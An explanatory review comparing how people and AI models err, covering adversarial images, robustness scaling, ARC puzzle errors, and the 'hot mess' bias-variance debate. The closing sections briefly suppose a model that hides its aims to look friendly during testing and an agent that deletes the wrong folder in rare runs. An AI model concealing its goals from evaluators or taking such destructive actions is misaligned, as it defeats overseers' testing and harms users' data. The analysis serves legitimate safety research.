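If adversarial images contain real evidence for the wrong class, people might be able to find it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports eight experiments in which 1,800 people guessed which label a network had given to a picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that show nothing in particular but are confidently labelled by a network. One was a round golden blob that the network called a bagel.

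Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's 74% of the time. Given 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines misclassify.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the second figure. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. This method would have counted 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement.

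| Images and choice of answers | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, one of eight | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
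| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with the network depended on the alternative labels offered. The network had labelled one image, which contained a fluorescent orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" stands out among random labels, but the researchers also offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could have an orange curve. Across ten images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with alternatives chosen this way, with chance at 25%. The network had been over 99% confident with all 1,000 classes available. For noise-like images that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was no better than chance.

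People in these experiments seem to use colour and rough shape to narrow down the options, while the network picks one class. The findings have limited bearing on error distance, because a fooling image has no right answer. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, a distinction that is lost when a network must output a label.

### Small changes that sway people

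Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used real photographs, which do have a right answer. They gave each of ten networks a filter that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then computed changes to the photographs that fooled all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The changes, of up to 32 levels, were visible but too small to alter what people saw when they had time to look.

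As a control, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of noise the same but fooled networks less than 1.5% of the time. People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, in what appear to be the same data. The upright changes fooled networks that were not used to compute them 57% to 89% of the time.

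In another condition, neither of the two choices was correct. For example, someone might be shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and asked to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of classes, people picked the class the picture had been altered towards significantly more than half the time, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see.

The experiment's design fixed how far the human errors fell from the correct answer, much as an attacker does by choosing the target in a targeted attack. A person who misread a cat could only answer "dog". People can evidently err in the same direction as networks, but we can't tell from this experiment how far off they would be if they could give any answer.

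Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the changes smaller, between 2 and 16 levels. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different wrong class, and chose which looked more like one of those classes, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 levels, people picked the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that had not been used to compute the changes picked that version on 85.3%.

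The human bias was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change. But people who were only asked to label an altered picture made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. The altered omelette looked very slightly more catlike to them, but they still called it an omelette.

### Changes computed on robust networks

The gap between people and networks looks very different when the attacker starts from a network that has had *adversarial training*. In this method, developers attack the network's training images throughout training, so that it learns to give the right answer despite the changes. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained this way, and a standard one, to compute changes to pictures. People then saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine animal categories.

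Changes from the standard network had almost no effect on people. Changes from a robust network, within the same limit on total size, stopped people naming the original animal in about 90% of answers. When the researchers designed changes to suggest a particular new category, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. People could be steered to a chosen category from almost any starting image, including unrelated photographs from the internet (55%) and pure noise (70%). In follow-up tests, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how much the changes disrupted people's answers. The changes had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a comparable robust network.

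These changes are larger than those in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, and the change is spread evenly, each pixel value can change by about 20 levels out of 255 within the limit.

It is debatable whether the people in this experiment made errors. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that human vision has no known adversarial examples in the strict sense, only pictures that are hard, ambiguous or illusory. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label of the unaltered photograph as the right answer, and by that standard a person who sees a dog in an altered picture of a fish has made an error fairly far from the right answer. But if most people see a dog, one could equally say that the picture now shows a dog. The right answer in image recognition normally comes from what people see,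 so a different standard is needed when people are the subjects of the attack.

The gap between model and human errors depends on how the network was trained. Image changes computed on standard networks can make them choose a class far from the correct one while barely affecting people. Changes computed on robust networks also affect people, who are roughly half as sensitive as the networks. The errors least like human ones therefore seem to reflect standard training more than anything inherent in machine vision.

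### Robustness and scale

Making networks robust is expensive. On CIFAR-10, the best networks label nearly all unaltered photographs correctly, but in early 2024 the best result under attack, with changes of up to 8 levels, was 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far scale could raise it. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the loss:

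L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant. Using the formula, the researchers trained a network that classified 73.71% of attacked images correctly. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much computing power goes into training. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

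The human baseline behind that estimate is based on little data. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. The researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, which gave an average human accuracy of 90.46%. This implies that the three were right on about 64% of the images they labelled. The baseline also doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them, because this attack was aimed at the network.

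The labelling showed that people and the network share some errors. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. These shared answers make up about 11% of the network's errors under attack, and they are exactly as far from the label as the human errors. With all 727 images removed, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, so most of the gap remains.

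Scale thus makes adversarial errors rarer, at least with adversarial training. The formula covers only how often the network fails, so it is harder to say whether the remaining errors are nearer to the target. Salvatore and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from 18 networks that differed in robustness. In the more robust networks, the images confidently assigned to a class varied in fewer directions and lay farther from other images, which should make the class harder to reach. But even in the most robust networks, these images varied in far more directions than real photographs do, and they began to make sense to people only in the few classes that came closest to photographs on this measure. Much of this evidence comes from small networks and tiny pictures, so the predicted plateau may not apply to large general-purpose models.

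### Irrelevant sentences

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to faint noise is a sentence unrelated to the question. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added remarks such as a fact about cats to maths problems and found that reasoning models became more likely to answer wrongly. The remark doesn't change the right answer, so the intended answer is clearer here than for an altered photograph. But the additional errors could be near misses, such as a slip in the last step, or answers that have no relation to the problem. Comparing models with people would require giving people the same problems, with and without the remark, and measuring how far off both groups' wrong answers are.

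## Wrong answers from language models and people on the same questions

Several research groups have given people and language models the same questions and compared their wrong answers. LeGris and colleagues, using the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), came closest to measuring how far both people's and models' wrong answers were from the correct ones. Other groups compared which wrong option people and models choose, or which questions they get wrong, but these comparisons are less informative about distance.

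### Wrong grids as edited programs

In one ARC puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent human error was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

LeGris and colleagues measured how far such an error is from the correct rule by having a language model edit a correct program to produce the wrong grid. The programs use a small language with 160 functions for tasks such as finding, recolouring and rotating shapes. The model made fifteen attempts at each grid, five each with limits of two, four and eight changed lines. The researchers ran every altered program and kept those whose output matched the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells except on the smallest grids. For the error above, an altered program that picks the rightmost shape instead of the least common one reproduces the wrong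 grid.

The language model only proposes edits, and running the program shows whether they work. Fifteen attempts could still miss a short edit, so the researchers also tried more than 16 million one-line changes to the correct programs. This search reproduced 25.8% of the human errors, about half as many as the language model's edits did. The language model had found 89% of these matches.

The researchers then tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B attempted 400 of the puzzles ten times each, and GPT-OSS-120B did so at three settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model writes out before it answers. Edited programs reproduced 52.4% of the human errors on these 400 puzzles, compared with 49.1% when puzzles the models did not attempt are included.

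| Solver | Accuracy | Errors that an edited program reproduced | Reproduced errors with an unrecognisable rule | Far errors, low and high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 33.4% | 21–58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 22.8% | 14–54% |
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 22.3% | 12–59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 9.7% | 5–51% |
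| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 9.6% | 5–53% |

About half of the human errors and slightly more of the model errors were therefore within a few edits of the correct rule. Among the models, this share fell as accuracy rose, which could mean that more accurate models make errors farther from the correct rule. But these shares exclude grids the researchers discarded for being only a cell or two off. Such grids made up 2.0% of the wrong grids from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 10.6% of those from Qwen3.5-27B. Counting them as near errors narrows the gap between the two models from about 11 percentage points to 7.

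Some failures have no measurable distance from the correct answer because they contain no valid grid. At high effort, this was true of more than a third of GPT-OSS-120B's failed attempts, either because the model ran out of space or because its answer was unreadable.

### Rules that are too simple

People and models both tended to oversimplify. Programs that reproduced human errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. The method tends to shorten programs, because an edit can make other lines redundant but can't add new ones. As a control, LeGris and colleagues had the language model edit programs while keeping their output grid correct, and these were 5.2% shorter. The remaining 13.9 percentage points reflect the errors themselves. The same difference was 14.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B, and for GPT-OSS-120B it grew from 15.3 points at high effort to 24.5 at low effort.

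The researchers interpret this as *satisficing*, or settling for a rule that is good enough instead of searching for one that fits everything. Among reproduced errors, 24% of the human ones came from a rule that gave the right output for at least one example, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and about 40% each for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and Qwen3.5-27B. About 7% of the reproduced errors from these two stronger configurations followed a rule that fitted every example and differed from the official rule only on the new grid, so these answers are arguably as valid as the official ones.

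Another language model sorted the reproduced errors into categories. The most common error for both people and models was relying on the wrong feature, such as picking the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. This accounted for 45.2% of the reproduced human errors. People also left out part of the rule (11.9%) or made the wrong kind of change to the right shapes (10.8%).

The category closest to a far error contains rules with no recognisable relation to the correct rule. It made up a third of GPT-OSS-120B's reproduced errors at low effort and a tenth at high effort, and people's share fell between the two. The sorting is imperfect. On 148 test errors with a known cause, the whole procedure gave the right category 76.4% of the time.

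The errors that no edited program reproduced are a bigger uncertainty. They may be farther from the correct rule, or they may follow a more complicated rule that the edits could not express. The low estimate in the table's last column counts only the unrecognisable rules as far errors, and the high estimate adds every unreproduced error. As the models become more accurate, the share of far errors drops sharply on the low estimate but changes little on the high one. The share would rise with accuracy only if the stronger models' unreproduced errors were farther from the correct rule than those of the weaker models.

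LeGris and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the functions that the edits added or removed. A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random model error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.74 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. For the same model at high effort and for Qwen3.5-27B, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which is not reliably better than guessing. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step, while models more often inserted arithmetic.

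The errors of stronger models may therefore be more humanlike, but those models also made fewer errors to train the classifiers on. The comparison covers only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model configuration made at least one reproduced error. Both models are open-weight, and the most capable models now solve nearly all the puzzles in this collection, leaving few errors to study.

### Choosing among wrong options

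Multiple-choice tests are a cruder way to compare errors, but they cover more subjects. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 questions in subjects from physics to reading comprehension, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, the researchers checked whether it had picked the wrong option students chose most often. Random guessing among the three wrong options would match the students' choice a third of the time.

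Qwen2.5 models picked it more than half the time, from 51.6% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 59.3% for the one with 72 billion. Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters picked it 49.2% to 54.2% of the time. These figures come from showing a model all four options and comparing the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option without showing the others, the share fell to between 38.7% and 43.7%. Much of the resemblance to students therefore depends on seeing the options side by side.

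Liu and colleagues don't report how often an individual student picks the wrong option most common among the other students. In an example they use to explain their scoring, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so the most common one accounts for 46% of the wrong answers (30/65). If real questions are like this, the larger models choose the most common wrong option more often than a typical student does.

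Asking models to imitate students does not clearly make their wrong answers more like those of real students. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models played students of different abilities in mathematics. The most common wrong answer among the simulated students was also the most common among real students on 31% to 47% of questions, only modestly more often than chance.

Ordinary multiple-choice questions can't reveal many errors that are far from the answer, because test writers choose wrong options that will tempt people. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, includes wrong options at different distances from the answer. When Gemma 3 27B was wrong, it favoured near matches over options from an unrelated group by 16.2 percentage points. The errors of a version with 270 million parameters were spread evenly, as if it were guessing. Errors were also spread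 almost evenly in Amharic, where the models did little better than chance. A model apparently has to understand something about a question before its errors tend to fall near the answer.

### Failing on different questions

Some tests have only one wrong option per question, so all errors are equally far from the right answer and researchers can compare only which questions people and models get wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often say warmer.

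People were right 71% of the time, and their accuracy depended on details that should not matter. They did better with someone north of Chicago who turns around than with someone north of a painting. In versions of the soup scenario, 79% correctly said that coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. When a second group of 70 people saw questions again, those who had been wrong the first time were about 3.8 times as likely to be wrong the second time, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

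The models had trouble with many of the same scenarios as people. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B preferred the right answer. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads respond mainly to the things in a scenario, such as the painting or Chicago, and others to the relation between them, such as "north of". Switching off the heads that respond to things made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off those that respond to relations had little effect. This suggests that the models' humanlike errors come from associations with particular things, which resembles the human habit of giving the most familiar response.

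The most accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87% of the time, while Gemma 4 12B, which matched people best, was right 61% of the time. The stronger models avoided many errors that people make. A model that is nearly always right also has little variation in accuracy to compare with people's.

LeGris and colleagues found much weaker agreement on ARC. The correlation between how hard puzzles were for people and for models was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the model configurations. The study found that people and models make similar kinds of error but mostly on different puzzles.

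In one recent test, the types of question that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of people and 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on questions that should be easy for anyone, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people, but the models did relatively badly on them.

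This correlation probably exaggerates the contrast. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it. Models are very good at mathematics, so only unusually tricky mathematics questions would pass this filter, and those are likely to be hard for people too. The human figures also cover 315 questions, while the figures for the 18 models cover only the 136 that passed later checks. This mismatch is less serious, since the five models used in writing the questions showed the same order of difficulty for the broad categories on all 315.

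In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) help explain how people and models can agree in one study and disagree in another. They gave people and three recent models 100 puzzles of five kinds, including mazes, sudoku and arithmetic. They estimated difficulty from the time people took and the amount of reasoning models wrote before a correct answer. Within each kind, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models.

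These results concern correct answers, and seconds and written reasoning are different measures, but the pattern fits the other studies fairly well. The same features can make a task harder for both people and models, even when the task as a whole is much harder for one than for the other. People and models will therefore look alike on a test that covers one kind of reasoning but very different on a test that mixes arithmetic with pictures.

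### How near the answers are

Kelly and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on how far current models' free answers fall from the target. For each question that a model got wrong, they had Claude Fable 5.2 examine one of that model's wrong answers. It classified 40% of these answers, including 173 of the 303 counting errors, as near misses, meaning that they were off by one or had a single wrong element. A second language model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of near misses at 32%.

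The remaining 60% to 68% are not necessarily far errors, because an answer with two wrong letters would not count as a near miss under this definition but could still be close to the target. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the standard solution to an altered riddle. This resembles people's tendency to fall back on frequent responses. Kelly and colleagues did not measure the distance of the human errors, but their examples suggest that people made some similar errors. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and three out of four added or left out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

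Human errors can also be stranger than model errors. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models were asked for the plurals of invented words. Both sometimes turned "sungus" into "sungi", following the pattern of irregular plurals. But people made a wider range of odd errors, including irrelevant words such as a Spanish "si" or "no". Such answers probably reflect inattention or confusion about the task, but they are still far from the intended answer.

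A wrong numerical answer can be close to the correct one in its digits but far from it in value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B thousands of sums to do without writing out any steps. About 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, even though 633 is off by 200.

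The reason seems to be how the model represents numbers. Levy and Geva found that its internal activity places each digit *d* on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so that 9 is next to 0. When they read off the digits separately, they recovered the whole number 91% of the time, but when they tried to read off its value directly, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. A disturbance to one digit can therefore change the hundreds as easily as the units. The model was also about as likely to misjudge which of two numbers was larger when they differed by a few units as when they differed by hundreds.

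Levy and Geva did not test people, who make some similar errors. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry a one will also be off by exactly 10 or 100. People's wrong answers in multiplication are likewise close to the right answer in the times tables, though not always in value. But someone estimating the sum in their head would probably be off by a small amount, and a reviewer who checks only whether a total looks about right would be more likely to miss 823 than 633. Llama 3 8B is an old, small model, though Levy and Geva saw a similar pattern in GPT-4o on sums of twenty numbers.

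A wrong answer can also be near because the model almost gave the right one. *The Shape of Wisdom* tested four models on facts about people, places, companies and films, and counted a wrong answer as a near miss only if the model picked the right multiple-choice option in at least three of four orderings of the options.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Wrong answers that were near misses in this sense |
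|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 6% |

Random guessing would meet this standard on about 5% of questions, and the smallest model did hardly better. It may simply have been bad at multiple choice, since it answered almost half of the open questions correctly.

In these near misses, the right answer was typically the first or second closest candidate to the model's internal state at the point where an answer first became readable. For other wrong answers, the right answer typically ranked between fourth and eighth. The written answer in a near miss can still be similar to the right answer or very different from it, since a model that nearly wrote "Argentina" may have written "Chile" or "Japan".

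### Scale and reasoning effort

Three of these studies compared models of very different sizes. *ADAGE* and *The Shape of Wisdom* both found a large difference between a very small model, whose errors or choices looked like guesses, and models with at least 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, and the resemblance to students grew slowly with size. Qwen2.5 picked the students' favourite wrong option 55.9% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 59.3% with 72 billion. The largest model made only 435 errors, so this rise could easily be chance. The questions it still got wrong may also have had unusually tempting wrong options.

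Larger models' errors therefore seem to be nearer to the target mainly because these models understand the question instead of guessing. There is little evidence here that errors keep moving closer once a model understands the question. LeGris and colleagues' comparison can't settle this, because Qwen3.5-27B has fewer total parameters than GPT-OSS-120B but uses about five times as many at each step, and the two models were also trained differently.

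The evidence on reasoning effort is clearer, because the same model ran at several settings. GPT-OSS-120B failed on 75 of every 100 attempts at the ARC puzzles at low effort and 28 at high effort. Among the wrong grids analysed, far errors per 100 attempts fell from about 13 to 1 on the low estimate above, and from about 35 to 8 on the high one. More effort also made the wrong rules less simplified and more consistent with the examples. Whether far errors became a smaller share of all errors depends on the errors that no edited program reproduced.

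More reasoning effort helps models much more on some kinds of question than on others. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would answer a whole set correctly four times in a row. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, this rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for questions about pictures. Errors of perception, such as miscounting objects that a person would easily count correctly, therefore make up a larger share of the errors that remain at higher effort. Many of them are close to the intended answer, but a reviewer may not expect them.

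More capable models can resemble people more in some comparisons and less in others. On ARC, the classifiers were given only errors, on puzzles where people and models both failed, and were worse at telling the stronger configurations from people. In everyday reasoning, Studdiford and Lupyan analysed all the questions, including those that only people got wrong, and found that the strongest models resembled people less.

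## Whether a model repeats its errors or scatters them

Most of the comparisons so far used one wrong answer per question. A model asked the same question again may repeat its mistake, make a different one or answer correctly. Hägele and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks many times to measure this. They wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

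### Bias and variance over repeated runs

The bias-variance decomposition traditionally describes what happens when researchers train a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed and repeated only the run. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, both summed over all questions.

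One of their versions for multiple choice represents each answer as a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences between lists. Suppose the right answer is A, and two models each answer ten times and are right four times. Model P picks B the other six times, and model Q picks B, C and D twice each. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its error is 2, and both models have an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. P's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which gives a bias² of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Q's is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

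| | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Model Q | 40% | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

Whenever P is wrong, it makes the same mistake, but its error-incoherence is not 0 because it sometimes gets the question right. A model that was always right on four questions out of ten, and always picked the same wrong option on each of the other six, would also be 40% accurate but have an error-incoherence of 0.

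The measure is easier to interpret when a result can only be right or wrong, such as when a program passes or fails a test. If the program fails in a share *q* of runs, the error is *q*, the bias² is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *q*, the probability that a failed run would succeed if repeated.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three leading reasoning models from the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (500 real software problems, scored by unit tests) and safety questions on topics such as being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the example questions in the prompt, so the variance on those two tests reflects changes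 in the prompt as well as chance.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Question difficulty could explain part of this, because models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

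This comparison rules out differences in question difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one could lead to any of them. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning effort setting, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which would be odd if extra reasoning were the cause.

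The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions.

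They also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger models ended closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose. These models always make the same move from the same position, so the variance comes from using 4,096 starting points. This is slightly different from measuring variance across repeated runs.

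### Scatter is not distance

A model's errors can be close to the correct answer or far from it, whether the model repeats them or scatters them. Here are four invented sets of answers to the question of when the Berlin Wall fell (1989).

| | Same answer each time | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1988, 1988, 1988 | 1988, 1990, 1991 |
| Far | 1789, 1789, 1789 | 1066, 1492, 1789 |

In the multiple-choice formula, every wrong option adds 2 to the error, whether it is almost right or absurd. The synthetic optimiser is an exception because its error is a distance from the target. Its average distance fell as model size increased, while error-incoherence rose.

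When a model's errors are scattered, testing can miss a rare one that falls far from the intended behaviour. Suppose an agent usually makes a harmless mistake but deletes the wrong folder in 1% of runs. Thirty test runs have only a 26% chance of including a deletion, while a thousand runs in actual use are almost certain to include one. If the agent deleted the wrong folder every time, the first test run would reveal the problem.

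Agents still vary a lot between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 191 tasks in web research and customer service. They measured an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. It may also be because consistent failure gets a high score, so a small model can score well on tasks it can never do.

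### Catching errors by asking again

Scattered errors are easier to remove than repeated ones. If we took the most common of many answers from each model, P's would be B, which is wrong, and Q's would be A, which is right. Hägele and colleagues tested a similar method by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change. The method is less useful for agents, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't start again.

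Resampling does little about errors that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models short science and trivia questions, and called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. This fits Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions, since short factual questions are probably more like those than hard reasoning problems are.

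Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that samples several answers and treats disagreement as a sign of error. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on scattered errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Adding a second model helped, because different models rarely make the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was self-consistent.

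A model's consistency can give false reassurance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts with how vulnerable they were to known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable. But an individual model was not more vulnerable on the concepts it applied most consistently.

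### Objections to the "hot mess" results

The best-known criticism of Hägele and colleagues is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent even though it makes hardly any errors.

The ratio can rise even while variance falls. If a program's failure rate on a test drops from 40% of runs to 10%, its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues say that bias and variance both fall as models grow. If so, a rising ratio means only that bias fell faster than variance.

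Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that the ratio describes what errors consist of, not how many there are. He would prefer RobertM's imagined model to one whose errors are mostly bias, because if the imagined model ever pursued a wrong goal, it would not pursue the same one on every run.

RobertM also objected that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that it clearly rose in two of the three settings, but those two were the synthetic optimiser and a survey of people's opinions. The third setting was the only one that measured repeated answers from language models, and its results were mixed. The revised blog post fairly describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent".

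A common misconception can lead a model to give the same wrong answer on every run, which counts as bias, and the hardest questions could have produced mostly errors of that kind. The result for longer tasks is therefore not trivial, although one reader commenting on RobertM's post called it trivial because harder tasks naturally lead to more mistakes. That reasoning would hold if all mistakes were scattered.

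The larger disagreement is about whether these results reveal anything about a model's goals. Hägele and colleagues took them as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM replied that consistent errors on these tests come from a lack of ability and reveal little about what a model would try to do. A model that hid its aims could also look scattered and friendly during testing. Sohl-Dickstein said such a model would count as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. He also said he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments.

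David Johnston, who defended the measure in the comments, argued that a capable system with a wrong goal would usually pick whatever action served that goal best, so its failures should be consistent. He took scattered failures as evidence that a system is not of this kind, though he thought the paper's evidence was extremely weak. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random, as it is in many games. One of the paper's authors accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and the revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The experiments are much better evidence about how models get questions wrong than about what goals they might pursue.

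*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* adds that scatter can have three causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and still choose badly. To test for the first cause, the post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides. If the error disappears, the agent had lost track of that information. The post predicts that losing track is the main cause but offers no data.

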